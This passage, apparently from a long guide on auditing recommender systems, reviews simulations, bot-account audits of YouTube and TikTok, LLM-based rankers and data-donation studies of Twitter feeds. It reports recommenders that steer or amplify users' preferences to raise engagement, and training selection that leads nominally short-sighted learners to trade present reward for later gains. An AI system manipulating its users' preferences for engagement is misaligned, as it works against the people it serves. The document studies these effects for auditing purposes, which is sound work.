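Step 4 compares the engagement the chosen items produce with what they would have produced if the user's preferences had followed the safe course. In the three-step example, the provocative items get 2.0 clicks from the changed user but would have got 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 from the original one. The gap of 0.8 measures the shift, and for the ordinary items the gap is zero.

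Suppose the new reward is actual engagement plus w times the engagement the original user would have given the same items. The provocative course scores 2.0 + 1.2w and the ordinary course scores 1.5 + 1.5w. At w = 1 the provocative course still scores higher, 3.2 to 3.0. The ordinary course scores higher only if w is above 5/3. An auditor who learns that a system has such a penalty should therefore ask how large it is.

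Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The table shows the average total engagement per user, first under the preferences users ended up with and then under the two safe alternatives.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

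The planning system produced the most engagement, but with items that users would originally have rated slightly below zero. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, though not as far. With the penalty, engagement was 30 per cent lower than with the planning system and about 8 per cent lower than with the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe the reduction as slight, but a company might consider a 30 per cent loss large.

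These figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which an auditor would not have. With preferences estimated from logs, the method still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but it understated the problem, estimating 2.05 for the planning system in the last column when the true figure was −1.09. An auditor could perhaps rely on such estimates to tell which of two systems shifts users more, but not by how much. Carroll and colleagues also designed the test to reward manipulation, by making users' choices less random once their preferences reached certain regions.

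Which shifts count as safe is open to dispute. Random items influence people too, and if most of a platform's videos are about sport, a random feed will mostly show sport. A system held to a user's initial preferences wouldn't adapt when those preferences change. As Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would go on seeing very little of it.

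Kanwal and Tran propose limits instead of a penalty. They compare a user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline system, and limit the shift per step and the total shift. If the limit per step is 0.1, a system could not raise the user's interest in provocative items from 0.4 to 0.8 at once, but could do so in four steps. A total limit below 0.4 would also prevent this gradual increase.

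### Evidence that deployed systems plan ahead

The main objection to these models is that many deployed recommenders don't plan ahead. X's scoring formula, for example, has no term for how today's post affects next month's clicks, so ranking posts by it is close to setting γ to zero.

Some platforms have used reinforcement learning, but the published effects are small. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube's version changed watch time by less than 1 per cent in live tests, where it was added to the existing recommender rather than replacing it. The method learns from the logs of earlier recommenders and can't evaluate videos that those recommenders had no chance of showing, which makes unusual strategies hard to discover. Another commenter on zdgroff's post points to a Facebook experiment that used reinforcement learning to adjust notifications, but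 could not tell from Facebook's paper whether a method that considered only immediate results would have done as well.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice. Experiments that find changes in taste don't measure this either, because a change in taste is not evidence that a system planned it. Direct evidence for Russell's claim is therefore thin, but recommenders could still change users considerably in two other ways, neither of which requires any single system to plan.

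### Drift that needs no planning

*When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2021), a summary of research at Facebook, assumes only that users drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from those that don't. The recommender responds by showing more of what suits them, which causes more drift. Bhagat and colleagues call this preference amplification and show that, without outside intervention, preferences never settle at a fixed point.

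This can add up quickly. Suppose a user with score s has a 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) chance of liking a certain kind of video, and each round of recommendations moves s 10 per cent further from zero. If a user starts at s = 0.2, after 20 rounds her score is about 1.35 and her chance of liking such videos has risen from 55 to 79 per cent. For a user who starts at −0.2, the chance falls from 45 to 21 per cent. These two users start out nearly alike and diverge even though the system optimised only for the next click. In the simulations by Bhagat and colleagues, the effect was stronger when the recommender chose less randomly and concentrated on its highest-scoring items.

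They also tried a remedy on a large video platform, ranking videos with borderline nudity lower for users who had consistently seen many of them. Those users saw fewer such videos, and overall engagement rose by 2 per cent. A system that was successfully steering people to maximise their long-term engagement would already have achieved that gain, so the result fits unplanned amplification better than deliberate steering. It does not establish that anyone's tastes had changed, since the reported results cover only exposure and engagement.

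Making a system short-sighted would remove the reward for changing users but would not stop this drift. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) similarly distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them.

### Product tests that select for changed users

The second route is through the company's own experiments. Suppose a platform tests two short-sighted versions of its recommender for three months and keeps the one with more total use. One version shows the provocative item first, perhaps because its estimate of the user's preferences is wrong. Over the three steps it gets 2.0 clicks, compared with 1.5 for the other, so the company keeps it. This happens without either version planning ahead, and the company may not know why one got more clicks.

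Krueger and colleagues studied an automated form of this selection. They trained many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best. One test was a simple game in which a learner could give up 0.5 points now to gain 1 point at the next step. A learner trained to maximise only the present reward should always refuse. Learners of the standard type did refuse without selection, but they often accepted when selection was applied to a large group. Even without selection, some learners trained by Q-learning with γ set to zero accepted 80 to 90 per cent of the time, in three of five runs, because their training mixed up the effect of the present choice with that of the previous one. Setting γ to zero therefore doesn't guarantee a short-sighted system.

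In a simulated news service, selection made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only with learners that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which suggests that weaker systems may be too inaccurate to benefit from changing their users. The mix of users also changed, because people who disliked the top articles used the service less. A recommender can therefore raise its measured accuracy by losing the users it predicts badly, and an auditor who studies only the remaining users would miss this. As in the other simulations, Krueger and colleagues programmed users' interests to drift, so they showed that selection can speed up drift but not that drift happens outside the simulation.

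They also tried rotating the learners between groups of users so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the news service. Long tests can catch harms that short ones miss, as with Facebook's notifications, but they also allow time for a change in users' tastes to improve the results, so they can favour the version that caused the change.

### Telling the explanations apart

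Clicks can also rise after a provocative item because the system has learned more about the user. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a recommender that underestimates a user's interest in a category, so it rarely shows her that category and never corrects the estimate. A temporary campaign that shows her the category can then have a lasting effect even if her tastes don't change, because the system updates its estimate from her responses. In the three-step example, the first provocative item might have been a poor guess, but her response to it helped the system predict which provocative items she likes.

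Each explanation predicts something different, and an auditor with access to the platform could check for it.

| Explanation | What the data should show | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The system plans ahead | Unpopular items early on, followed by more clicks | Retrain it to consider only the next click, and see whether the early items disappear |
| Product tests select for changed users | The same pattern in versions that do not plan | Compare the winners of short and long tests |
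| Tastes drift | Items that are good bets at every step, from a steadily narrower range | Widen the feed for some users and see whether their tastes move less |
| The system knows the user better | More clicks, but unchanged choices from a fixed set of items | Offer users the same set before and after |

### What simulations of the feedback loop find

Other simulations follow whole populations of users over many rounds of recommendation and retraining. In an early example from 2018, Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users and six recommenders, one of which chose at random and one of which knew every user's true preferences. They measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number either had consumed. Two users with ten items each and five in common scored 5/15, or 0.33. When a recommender trained only once, similar users became slightly more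 alike, but the effect then faded. When it retrained at every step, on behaviour it had already influenced, they kept growing more alike without getting any more value from what they consumed.

Only users' behaviour changed, because Chaney and colleagues fixed every user's preferences at the start. They also assumed that users already knew, on average, 98 per cent of an item's value to them. The recommenders therefore had little information to add, which may partly explain why users gained so little.

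More recent simulations start from real records. In 2025 Barlacchi and colleagues used Amazon purchase histories to simulate shoppers who relied on recommendations to varying degrees. As the shoppers relied more on recommendations, they became up to 110 per cent more similar to one another with one algorithm and up to 33 per cent less similar with another.

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), the group's next study, revised the earlier finding that recommendations lead individual shoppers to buy more varied things. It simulated two years of choices by Amazon shoppers and Last.fm listeners. Each person's choices became less varied over time, however often they followed recommendations. A single comparison at the end had made recommendations look beneficial because the people who followed them more had made more varied choices from the start.

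Choices also became less varied among users who never followed a recommendation, and the recommender can't have caused that. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which drew 80 per cent of a user's options from items already popular with everyone or with that user. The concentration of sales on a few products is better evidence of an effect, because it depended on how often users followed recommendations. With one algorithm, coffee sold 36 per cent more when recommendations determined 80 per cent of choices than when they determined 20 per cent, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86 per cent. These effects were much milder in the music data.

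In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate shoppers. Each simulated shopper had a profile based on a real Amazon customer's history, chose one of five recommended items in each of 15 rounds and revised its profile every five rounds. In most cases the range of categories recommended narrowed. Yang and colleagues conclude that it generally narrows less with generative recommenders than with traditional ones. Generative recommenders produce an item's code piece by piece, as a language model produces text, while traditional ones score each item separately. For office products, the final overlap between different users' recommendations was 0.223 with one traditional system and 0.064 with one generative system. For toys, however, the same generative system had the highest final overlap of the four systems tested,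 at 0.057.

These shoppers had to choose one of the five items every time, whereas a real customer who found them all dull could leave. A language model also generated their changes in taste, which may not match how real people change. *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems* (Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach, 2026) makes even simpler assumptions. Its simulated users pick at random from 30 recommended items and nearly always like what they pick. It found that re-ranking methods to reduce popularity bias can have lasting benefits if designers configure them well. This helps explain how algorithms respond to their own data, but it can't show whether people would accept the re-ranked items.

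Few of these models include users who resist a recommender's influence. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) does, by simulating people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from changing much. If many real users do this, simulations that leave it out overstate how much a recommender can change them.

An auditor can check some of these assumptions against a platform's logs. When Carroll and colleagues gave their model a wrong rule for how preferences lead to choices, it also predicted choices less accurately, so poor predictions are a warning sign. A stricter check would be to fit a simulation to data from one recommender and test whether it predicts what users did after the platform switched to another. A simulation that passed could still be wrong about preferences, because different preferences can produce the same clicks, as with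 Alice and Bob.

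## Testing what is recommended with automated accounts and paired adverts

Auditors can use automated accounts to test what YouTube or TikTok actually shows users. Simulations can't establish this, though they can suggest how a recommender might affect users.

### How an automated-account audit works

An auditor creates matched accounts and trains each one on a script, usually a list of videos to watch. The scripts might differ only in the political leaning of the videos. The auditor then records what the platform recommends to each account, labels the recommendations and compares the groups of accounts.

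Matching the accounts takes care, because a platform can infer things about a user from her device and location as well as from what she watches. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used 21 phones of the same model. They gave every account an age between 22 and 24, faked each phone's location and reset the phones every week so that nothing carried over. Running accounts in a web browser is far easier, but most people use apps, and the recommendations there may differ, as AlgorithmWatch's *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) points out.

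Auditors of YouTube also have to decide whether to log in. For *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) wanted 100,000 accounts, too many to register with Google, so they used logged-out browsers that YouTube could recognise by their cookies. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) found that viewing history affected recommendations differently when a browser was logged out. They registered more than 150 accounts and cleared the viewing histories between runs.

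An audit's results apply to users who behave like its scripted accounts. An account that watches only very right-wing videos, for 30 seconds each, gives the system a clear signal, but hardly any real users behave that way. The scripts can also differ in ways the auditor did not intend. Ibrahim and colleagues matched their Democratic and Republican channels by followers and likes, but 8 of the 12 Democratic channels belonged to officeholders, while the Republican ones more often belonged to independent creators. TikTok's recommendations may partly reflect that difference.

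An audit needs many accounts because two identical accounts that watch identical videos still get different recommendations. Recording more videos from one account is a poor substitute, since an early recommendation can affect all the later ones. An audit that follows new accounts for a week also can't show what happens to people who have used the app for years.

Automated accounts also fail, and only 323 of the 567 runs that Ibrahim and colleagues attempted were usable. TikTok blocked some accounts as bots, and others lost their internet connection. If a platform blocked one party's accounts more often, the remaining accounts might no longer be comparable. An earlier version of the study, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), describes a partial remedy. The researchers paired accounts from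 opposite sides in the same state and week, and cut the longer record to the length of the shorter one. They dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos each.

Labelling is probably the step where errors are easiest to overlook. An auditor can ask people to label videos, but people disagree, and they can't watch hundreds of thousands of them. Another method infers a video's politics from its audience. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, looked up which well-known partisans each video's sharers on Twitter followed, and calculated

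slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

where R and L are the numbers of right-wing and left-wing partisans followed. If the sharers follow 30 on the right and 10 on the left, the slant is 20/40, or 0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1. The method fails for videos that few people share, and it can mislabel a video that people share in order to mock it.

Language models can label far more videos than people can, but their errors can distort estimates of how common a rare category is. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used a model that caught 88 per cent of the conspiratorial or extreme videos in a test set, while 62 per cent of the videos it flagged were in fact conspiratorial or extreme. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommended videos are conspiratorial. With the same error rates, the model would find 88 of them and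 wrongly flag about 54 others, so the share would appear to be 14 per cent instead of 10. A comparison between two groups of accounts can still be valid if the model makes the same mistakes for both, but not if it is, for example, more likely to mislabel right-wing videos as extreme.

### YouTube recommendations to partisan accounts

Haroon and colleagues trained YouTube accounts in five categories, from very left to very right, by having each account watch 100 videos from its category. They then recorded each account's homepage and had it follow "up next" recommendations for 20 steps, as autoplay would.

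The homepages mostly matched the accounts' training. The first video shown was very left-wing for 58 per cent of the very-left accounts and very right-wing for 65.5 per cent of the very-right ones. Among the first eight videos, the figures fell to 33.6 and 48 per cent. However, for about 16 per cent of the very-left accounts, the first video came from the right or very right.

Following the recommendations led the very-right accounts to 37 per cent more very right-wing videos by the end of the trail. The very-left accounts had no such increase. The matching videos hardly became more extreme, with the average slant moving from 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. These changes are statistically significant, but with 100,000 accounts even tiny changes will be. In the 2022 version of the study, Haroon and colleagues concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly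 radical content". In the published version they no longer found a meaningful increase in extremity, so an auditor should cite the published version.

They also counted recommendations from a list of "problematic" channels. The share rose from 1.2 per cent at the first step to 2.5 per cent at the tenth, and 36 per cent of accounts encountered at least one. So many accounts can encounter one, even when the share is small, because each account receives many recommendations. If each of 20 videos has a 2 per cent chance of coming from the list, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. How worrying this is depends on the list, which includes channels labelled "QAnon" and "WhiteIdentitarian" but also "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative". Many people would not consider a socialist channel and a white nationalist one similarly harmful.

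Some results suggested a lean to the right. Accounts trained on an equal mix of very left-wing and very right-wing videos got mostly right-wing recommendations, and centrist accounts got more right-wing videos than centrist ones. But the audit can't show whether YouTube favoured these videos or had more right-wing videos that suited the accounts. It also can't show how many of the videos people would click on, since the accounts accepted every recommendation on the trail.

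### Counterfactual bots

Suppose 65 per cent of the videos recommended to an automated account with a right-wing history are right-wing. A real person with the same history might have chosen right-wing videos 90 per cent of the time, so following the recommendations would make her viewing more moderate, even though they look like a filter bubble. To tell whether the algorithm or the user is responsible for partisan viewing, an auditor needs to know what such a person went on to watch.

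Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the desktop browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories, 32 of them centrist and 93 with substantial far-right viewing. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person had watched. The second always took the top sidebar recommendation, the third picked at random from the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage.

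Up to the sixtieth video, YouTube had the same information about all four accounts, so their histories can't explain a later difference. After that, the real person chose the videos for one account, while the other three took whatever the recommender offered. If the person's next videos have an average partisan score of 0.15 and those of an account that follows the recommender average 0.05, the difference of 0.10 comes from the person's choices. If that account's average were higher than hers, the recommender would be pushing her towards more partisan videos.

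All three autopilot accounts generally watched less partisan videos than the real users did. The difference was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a user's history. Homepage recommendations moderated viewing most and random sidebar recommendations least. The difference did not change systematically over the 60 steps, so there was no sign of a rabbit hole. A further experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results.

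Real users who had just watched several far-right videos in a row tended to watch more of them afterwards. Automated accounts with the same recent history that then followed recommendations watched fewer. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that watching several in a row signals a change in what the user wants, and that YouTube's recommendations don't shift too much in response.

They also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. After about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly, with a few far-right videos still appearing there after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the sidebar adjusted just as fast but the homepage took even longer. Someone trying to leave a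 political niche on YouTube might therefore do better to ignore the homepage for a while.

The design is a clear improvement on comparing accounts with invented tastes, but it doesn't rule out the recommender's influence on the real person's behaviour. She may have clicked on recommendations too, choosing the most partisan ones on offer. The experiment compares her choices with passively following recommendations, so it can't show what she would have watched on YouTube without them. Earlier recommendations may also have helped form the taste that Hosseinmardi and colleagues attribute to her. If a feed slowly made someone partisan over five years, researchers who started the experiment in the fifth year would attribute her partisanship to her own taste.

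The results also have narrower limits. They apply only to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content. The histories exclude viewing on phones, and the accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers scored whole channels, so a moderate video on a partisan channel counted as partisan. An average can also hide a few extreme recommendations among many moderate ones.

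The two audits are therefore compatible, because they compared recommendations with different things. Haroon and colleagues compared them with the accounts' assigned politics and found that they often matched, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared them with what similar people chose and found them milder. It is less clear whether YouTube leans left or right overall. *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests* (Dolan, 2023) reports on an audit in which YouTube moved accounts away from far-right videos faster than from far-left ones. That audit found a lean to the left in how easily accounts could leave such videos, whereas Haroon and colleagues found a lean to the right in what accounts were shown.

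### TikTok: one test and its failed replication

In July 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on hundreds of automated TikTok accounts that it had programmed to linger on videos about particular subjects. TikTok quickly showed them more videos on those subjects. One account that lingered on sadness and depression was getting a stream of depressing videos within half an hour. According to AlgorithmWatch, researchers in Finland repeated the experiment that December and found no rabbit hole.

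TikTok could have changed its algorithm in the months between the tests, or there may have been fewer suitable videos for accounts in Finland. The two groups might also have required different amounts of repetition before calling a feed a rabbit hole. Repeating the first test can't settle this, because the recommendations depend on what millions of other users have done since. Saving every recommendation would at least let others apply a different definition to the same data.

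Even a successful replication would not show how the feed affects people. A person might get bored or call a friend, but an account programmed to linger on every sad video does neither. *Der Spiegel* also reported that, according to internal TikTok documents, the feed held back some videos that users would find interesting because a little frustration made the app more addictive. A test that measures only how narrow a feed becomes would not detect this.

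### Political skew on TikTok in the 2024 US election

Ibrahim and colleagues carried out a much larger audit of TikTok between 30 April and 11 November 2024. Each week they created 21 accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. The partisan accounts spent a day watching up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then six days watching what TikTok recommended. Three accounts in Georgia skipped the day of partisan videos to imitate people with no interest in politics. Altogether the accounts watched 284,093 recommended videos.

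Three language models classified the videos from their transcripts, voting on whether each was political and which side it supported or attacked. Transcripts were available for only 26 per cent of the recommendations. The researchers checked that these videos resembled the rest, but the method still misses political messages conveyed by images or tone of voice.

Republican accounts got about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts, and Democratic accounts got about 7.5 per cent more from the other side. These are apparently percentage points, since the relative gap in opposing content was much larger. Most of the gap in opposing content came from videos attacking the party the account supported. Anti-Democratic videos made up 14.2 per cent of the partisan videos shown to Democratic accounts, while anti-Republican videos made up 5.8 per cent of those shown to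 Republican accounts. Videos praising the other party were about equally rare for both groups, at 2.9 and 2.3 per cent.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether the skew arose because Republican videos were more popular. They built 48 models of a feed driven only by public measures such as likes, comments and followers, and none produced a skew as large as the one observed. This weakens the popularity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because TikTok also has data that outsiders lack, such as how long people watch each video before swiping away. The researchers accept that they can't tell whether the skew came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else.

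Practical problems left gaps in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. The team lost its Texas phones for weeks in the summer when nobody could get to them, and the Texas results cover 18 weeks, compared with 27 in Georgia. After 11 November TikTok became better at detecting bots and the audit had to stop, so it can't show whether the skew outlasted the election.

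The researchers also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users. Republicans were more likely to report an increase in Republican content than Democrats were to report an increase in Democratic content. This is consistent with the audit, but the survey asked users to recall a whole year, and Donald Trump had won an election during that year. The changes they reported may therefore reflect the news as much as the algorithm. The audit measured exposure but not its effect on viewers' opinions.

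### Eight accounts in Saxony-Anhalt

The campaign group Global Witness ran a far smaller test before the state election in Saxony-Anhalt, Germany, on 6 September 2026. TikTok showed seven of the group's eight accounts more right-wing posts than left-wing ones. If each account had been equally likely to see more posts from either side, at least seven of the eight would see more from the same side about 7 per cent of the time. The accounts also drew on the same pool of videos in the same weeks, so they provide less evidence than eight independent tests would.

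In *TikTok vor der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*, a fact-check for the site Mimikama, Wannenmacher (2026) questions what Global Witness counted as "right" and identifies an arithmetic error in its report. The definition matters because a surplus of posts supporting the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD) would be a different finding from a surplus of posts that an analyst considers broadly conservative.

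The other difficulty is the supply of posts. In *AfD ist Partei mit größter Sichtbarkeit auf TikTok*, Baack (2026) describes University of Potsdam research that found the AfD's lead candidate had by far the greatest visibility of any political account in the state. A feed that simply showed popular posts would therefore have shown him often. But earlier recommendations presumably helped to make him popular, so his visibility doesn't rule out bias in the algorithm. An auditor could learn more by comparing each party's share of published posts with its share of recommendations.

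### What happens when language models rank the videos

Audits of existing feeds may not apply to recommenders that rank items with language models. Ghasemian and colleagues tested this with the sidebar recommendations that the counterfactual bots had collected. They gave a language model summaries of ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 videos YouTube then suggested, and asked it to rank the 30 to suit that person. They repeated this for 9,848 stretches of viewing by 97 people, and focused on people with right-leaning histories because they had few left-leaning histories to study.

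They scored each ranking by the probability that a video of one kind appears above a video of another kind. Suppose a list of five has congenial videos, meaning ones that share the viewer's political side, in first and third place. Pairing each congenial video with each of the others gives six pairs, and the congenial one is higher in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83. A random order scores 0.5 on average.

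YouTube's own order scored 0.50 for congenial videos. The three language models scored between 0.59 and 0.71, although nobody had asked them to consider politics. For conspiratorial or extreme videos YouTube scored 0.48, and the models differed:

| Instruction to the model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.6 Sol | Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit the viewer's history | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Suit the history, but broaden the range of views and demote conspiratorial or extreme videos | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

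With the plain instruction, two of the models moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list. The share of these videos in the top five places, with higher places given more weight, rose from 0.20 to 0.35. Sol had no significant effect. In a separate test, it also refused 590 of 600 requests to favour partisan content. Its training may have made it more cautious, but outsiders can't check this.

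The longer instruction reduced this exposure with all three models. It also made the rankings less relevant to the viewer's history than the plain instruction did, though they were still at least as relevant as YouTube's order. A company that ranks videos with a language model can therefore change political exposure with a few sentences of instructions, and an auditor should ask to see them.

A much simpler method, which ranked videos by how closely their text resembled the viewer's history, showed the same tendency as the language models, scoring 0.69 for congenial videos and 0.68 for conspiratorial or extreme ones. Subject and political side usually go together, so a system that matches one tends to match the other. Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two by constructing artificial histories and lists. When the choice was between the same subject from the opposing side and a different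 subject from the viewer's own side, the language models favoured the same subject for abortion and immigration but tended to favour the same side for elections.

The study reorders videos that YouTube had already selected, and nobody watched the results, so it can't show how a complete system would change as people responded to it. The labels are also rough, since two research assistants agreed only moderately about which videos were conspiratorial or extreme. GPT-4o-mini both labelled and ranked the videos, so its ranking could share the labels' mistakes. The other two models are a useful check because they did not label the videos they ranked.

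### Paired tests for demographic bias

Some biases are easier to test by changing the item instead of the account. In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture containing both Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and the site's automatic cropping cut out Obama, the darker-skinned of the two. According to AlgorithmWatch, Twitter withdrew the tool, and later tests confirmed that it favoured certain skin tones. Repeating the test with the faces swapped and with many other pairs rules out explanations such as the lighting or position of the faces, which a single picture cannot do.

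Auditors can use the same approach for job adverts. An auditor might buy two adverts on a social network, one for a mechanic and one for a nursery worker, with the same design, budget and schedule. Both target the same audience, which is half men and half women, but the platform's system decides who in that audience sees each advert, based partly on who it predicts will respond. Many platforms tell advertisers the age and sex of the people each advert reached, so the auditor can compare the two reports.

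The pair is necessary because one advert would be hard to interpret. If 60 per cent of the people who saw the mechanic advert were men, the cause might be that shops were paying more to reach women that week, which would affect both adverts. If 60 per cent of the people who saw the nursery advert were also men, there would be no sign that the role made a difference. If 20 per cent were men, the 40-percentage-point gap would be linked to the role.

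Such a gap shows that men and women in the same audience had different chances of seeing a vacancy, but not why. The platform may be repeating a stereotype from its data, or more of the men in the audience may be trained mechanics. To tell these explanations apart, an auditor can advertise the same role, with the same requirements, at two companies, one employing mostly men and the other mostly women. Differences in qualifications could not easily explain a gap between those two adverts, though men and women might still differ in which company interests them.

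The auditor should repeat the test with several pairs of roles and several pictures. Showing the adverts to more people makes the percentages more precise, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that one unusual picture caused the gap. The system also learns from clicks while the adverts run, so a gap in the first few hours is more likely to come from what the platform had already learned about men and women, while one that grows over several days may also reflect who clicked on these adverts.

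## Comparing real users' feeds with what they say they want

To find out whether people want what a recommender shows them, auditors need real users, not automated accounts, to share their feeds and answer questions about them. Researchers call this data donation.

### How data donation works

The auditor first recruits users through a paid survey panel or publicity. Participants usually install a browser extension that records the posts a site shows them. The auditor also needs a comparison feed, typically each participant's chronological feed. Because both feeds come from the same person at the same time, differences between people can't explain a difference between the feeds.

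Auditors need to check how the comparison feed is ranked. According to NDTV, X now uses its AI model Grok to rank the "Following" feed unless the user switches back to chronological order. An auditor who recorded that feed without changing the setting would be comparing two algorithmic feeds. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* warns of a further problem when one account browses both feeds, because the account's engagement with one may update the platform's predictions for the other.

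The auditor then asks users either about each post or about their general values. Asking about each post is precise but tires users, so it can cover only a few posts. Asking about general values lets the auditor compare the answers with thousands of posts, but a person or a language model has to judge which values each post expresses.

Finally, the auditor calculates how much the ranking raises each kind of content. If users rated the posts, the auditor subtracts each user's average rating for chronological posts from their average for ranked posts, then averages the differences across users. For example, a user whose ranked posts average 0.8 for anger and whose chronological posts average 0.5 has a difference of 0.3. If the auditor only has counts of posts, they usually calculate an amplification ratio instead.

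### Working out an amplification ratio

Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, calculate the ratio from the posts published by the accounts a user follows:

amplification = (fraction of one kind of post displayed ÷ fraction of all posts displayed − 1) × 100%

Suppose those accounts publish 1,000 posts in two weeks and the user sees 200 of them, or 20 per cent. Of the 1,000, 50 contain insults or threats, and the user sees 15 of these, or 30 per cent. The amplification is 30/20 − 1, or 50 per cent. These posts make up 5 per cent of what the accounts publish and 7.5 per cent of what the user sees, a difference of 2.5 percentage points.

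For the volunteers in the French audit, Twitter's ranking amplified toxic tweets by 48.7 per cent in early 2023. About 2.2 per cent of all tweets from accounts they followed were toxic, compared with about 3.3 per cent of the ones Twitter showed in their feeds. In an earlier month the amplification was 32 per cent. These figures leave out tweets from accounts the volunteers didn't follow, which made up about 37 per cent of their feeds, because there is no obvious pool of such tweets to compare them with.

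The same audit found that the ranking amplified like-minded accounts by 21 per cent for left and centre-left participants but reduced them by 24 per cent for centre-right participants. The centre-right group had only 33 people, and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 3 to 44 per cent.

### Twitter's own study of political amplification

Twitter could make this comparison without volunteers. When it introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of its users on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared them with a sample of users with the ranked feed. They counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given set, so an amplification of 100 per cent means ranking doubled a party's reach.

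The study covered 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries from April to August 2020. In six countries, ranking amplified the main party of the right more than the main party of the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where ranking amplified the Liberals by 43 per cent and the Conservatives by 167 per cent. In Britain the figures were 112 per cent for Labour and 176 per cent for the Conservatives. There was no significant difference in Germany. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate parties in the same country.

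All the parties gained, perhaps partly because ranked feeds include strangers' tweets and keep people on the site longer. The differences between the parties' gains are therefore more informative than the gains themselves.

Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they looked at politicians individually. This is compatible with their result for whole parties, because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and ranking raises every politician's reach from 100 people to 200. In the chronological feed, nobody sees more than one of these politicians, so each party reaches 200 people. If ranking then shows both of one party's politicians to the same 200 people, that party still reaches only 200, while the other party reaches 400 if its politicians' audiences don't overlap. An auditor who reports that an algorithm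 favours a party should therefore say whether the result is for individual politicians or for the party as a whole.

Huszár and colleagues think their figures probably understate the effect, because users with chronological feeds still saw tweets that users with ranked feeds had shared. Twitter had also used comparisons between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm being tested kept changing. The study did not establish why the right gained more, or whether users wanted the tweets that the ranking algorithm showed them.

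### Which tweets users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users about their feeds for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed, covering the page so the person couldn't read them yet. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Some took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 sets of ratings.

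The table combines the published effects with the raw averages from the appendix of the preprint, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

| Measure | Chronological | Ranked | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed (0 = not at all) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Share of tweets with a partisan attack on the other side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
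| Reader's feeling about the opposing side after the tweet (0 = no change) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wants to see such tweets (−1 = no, 1 = yes) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

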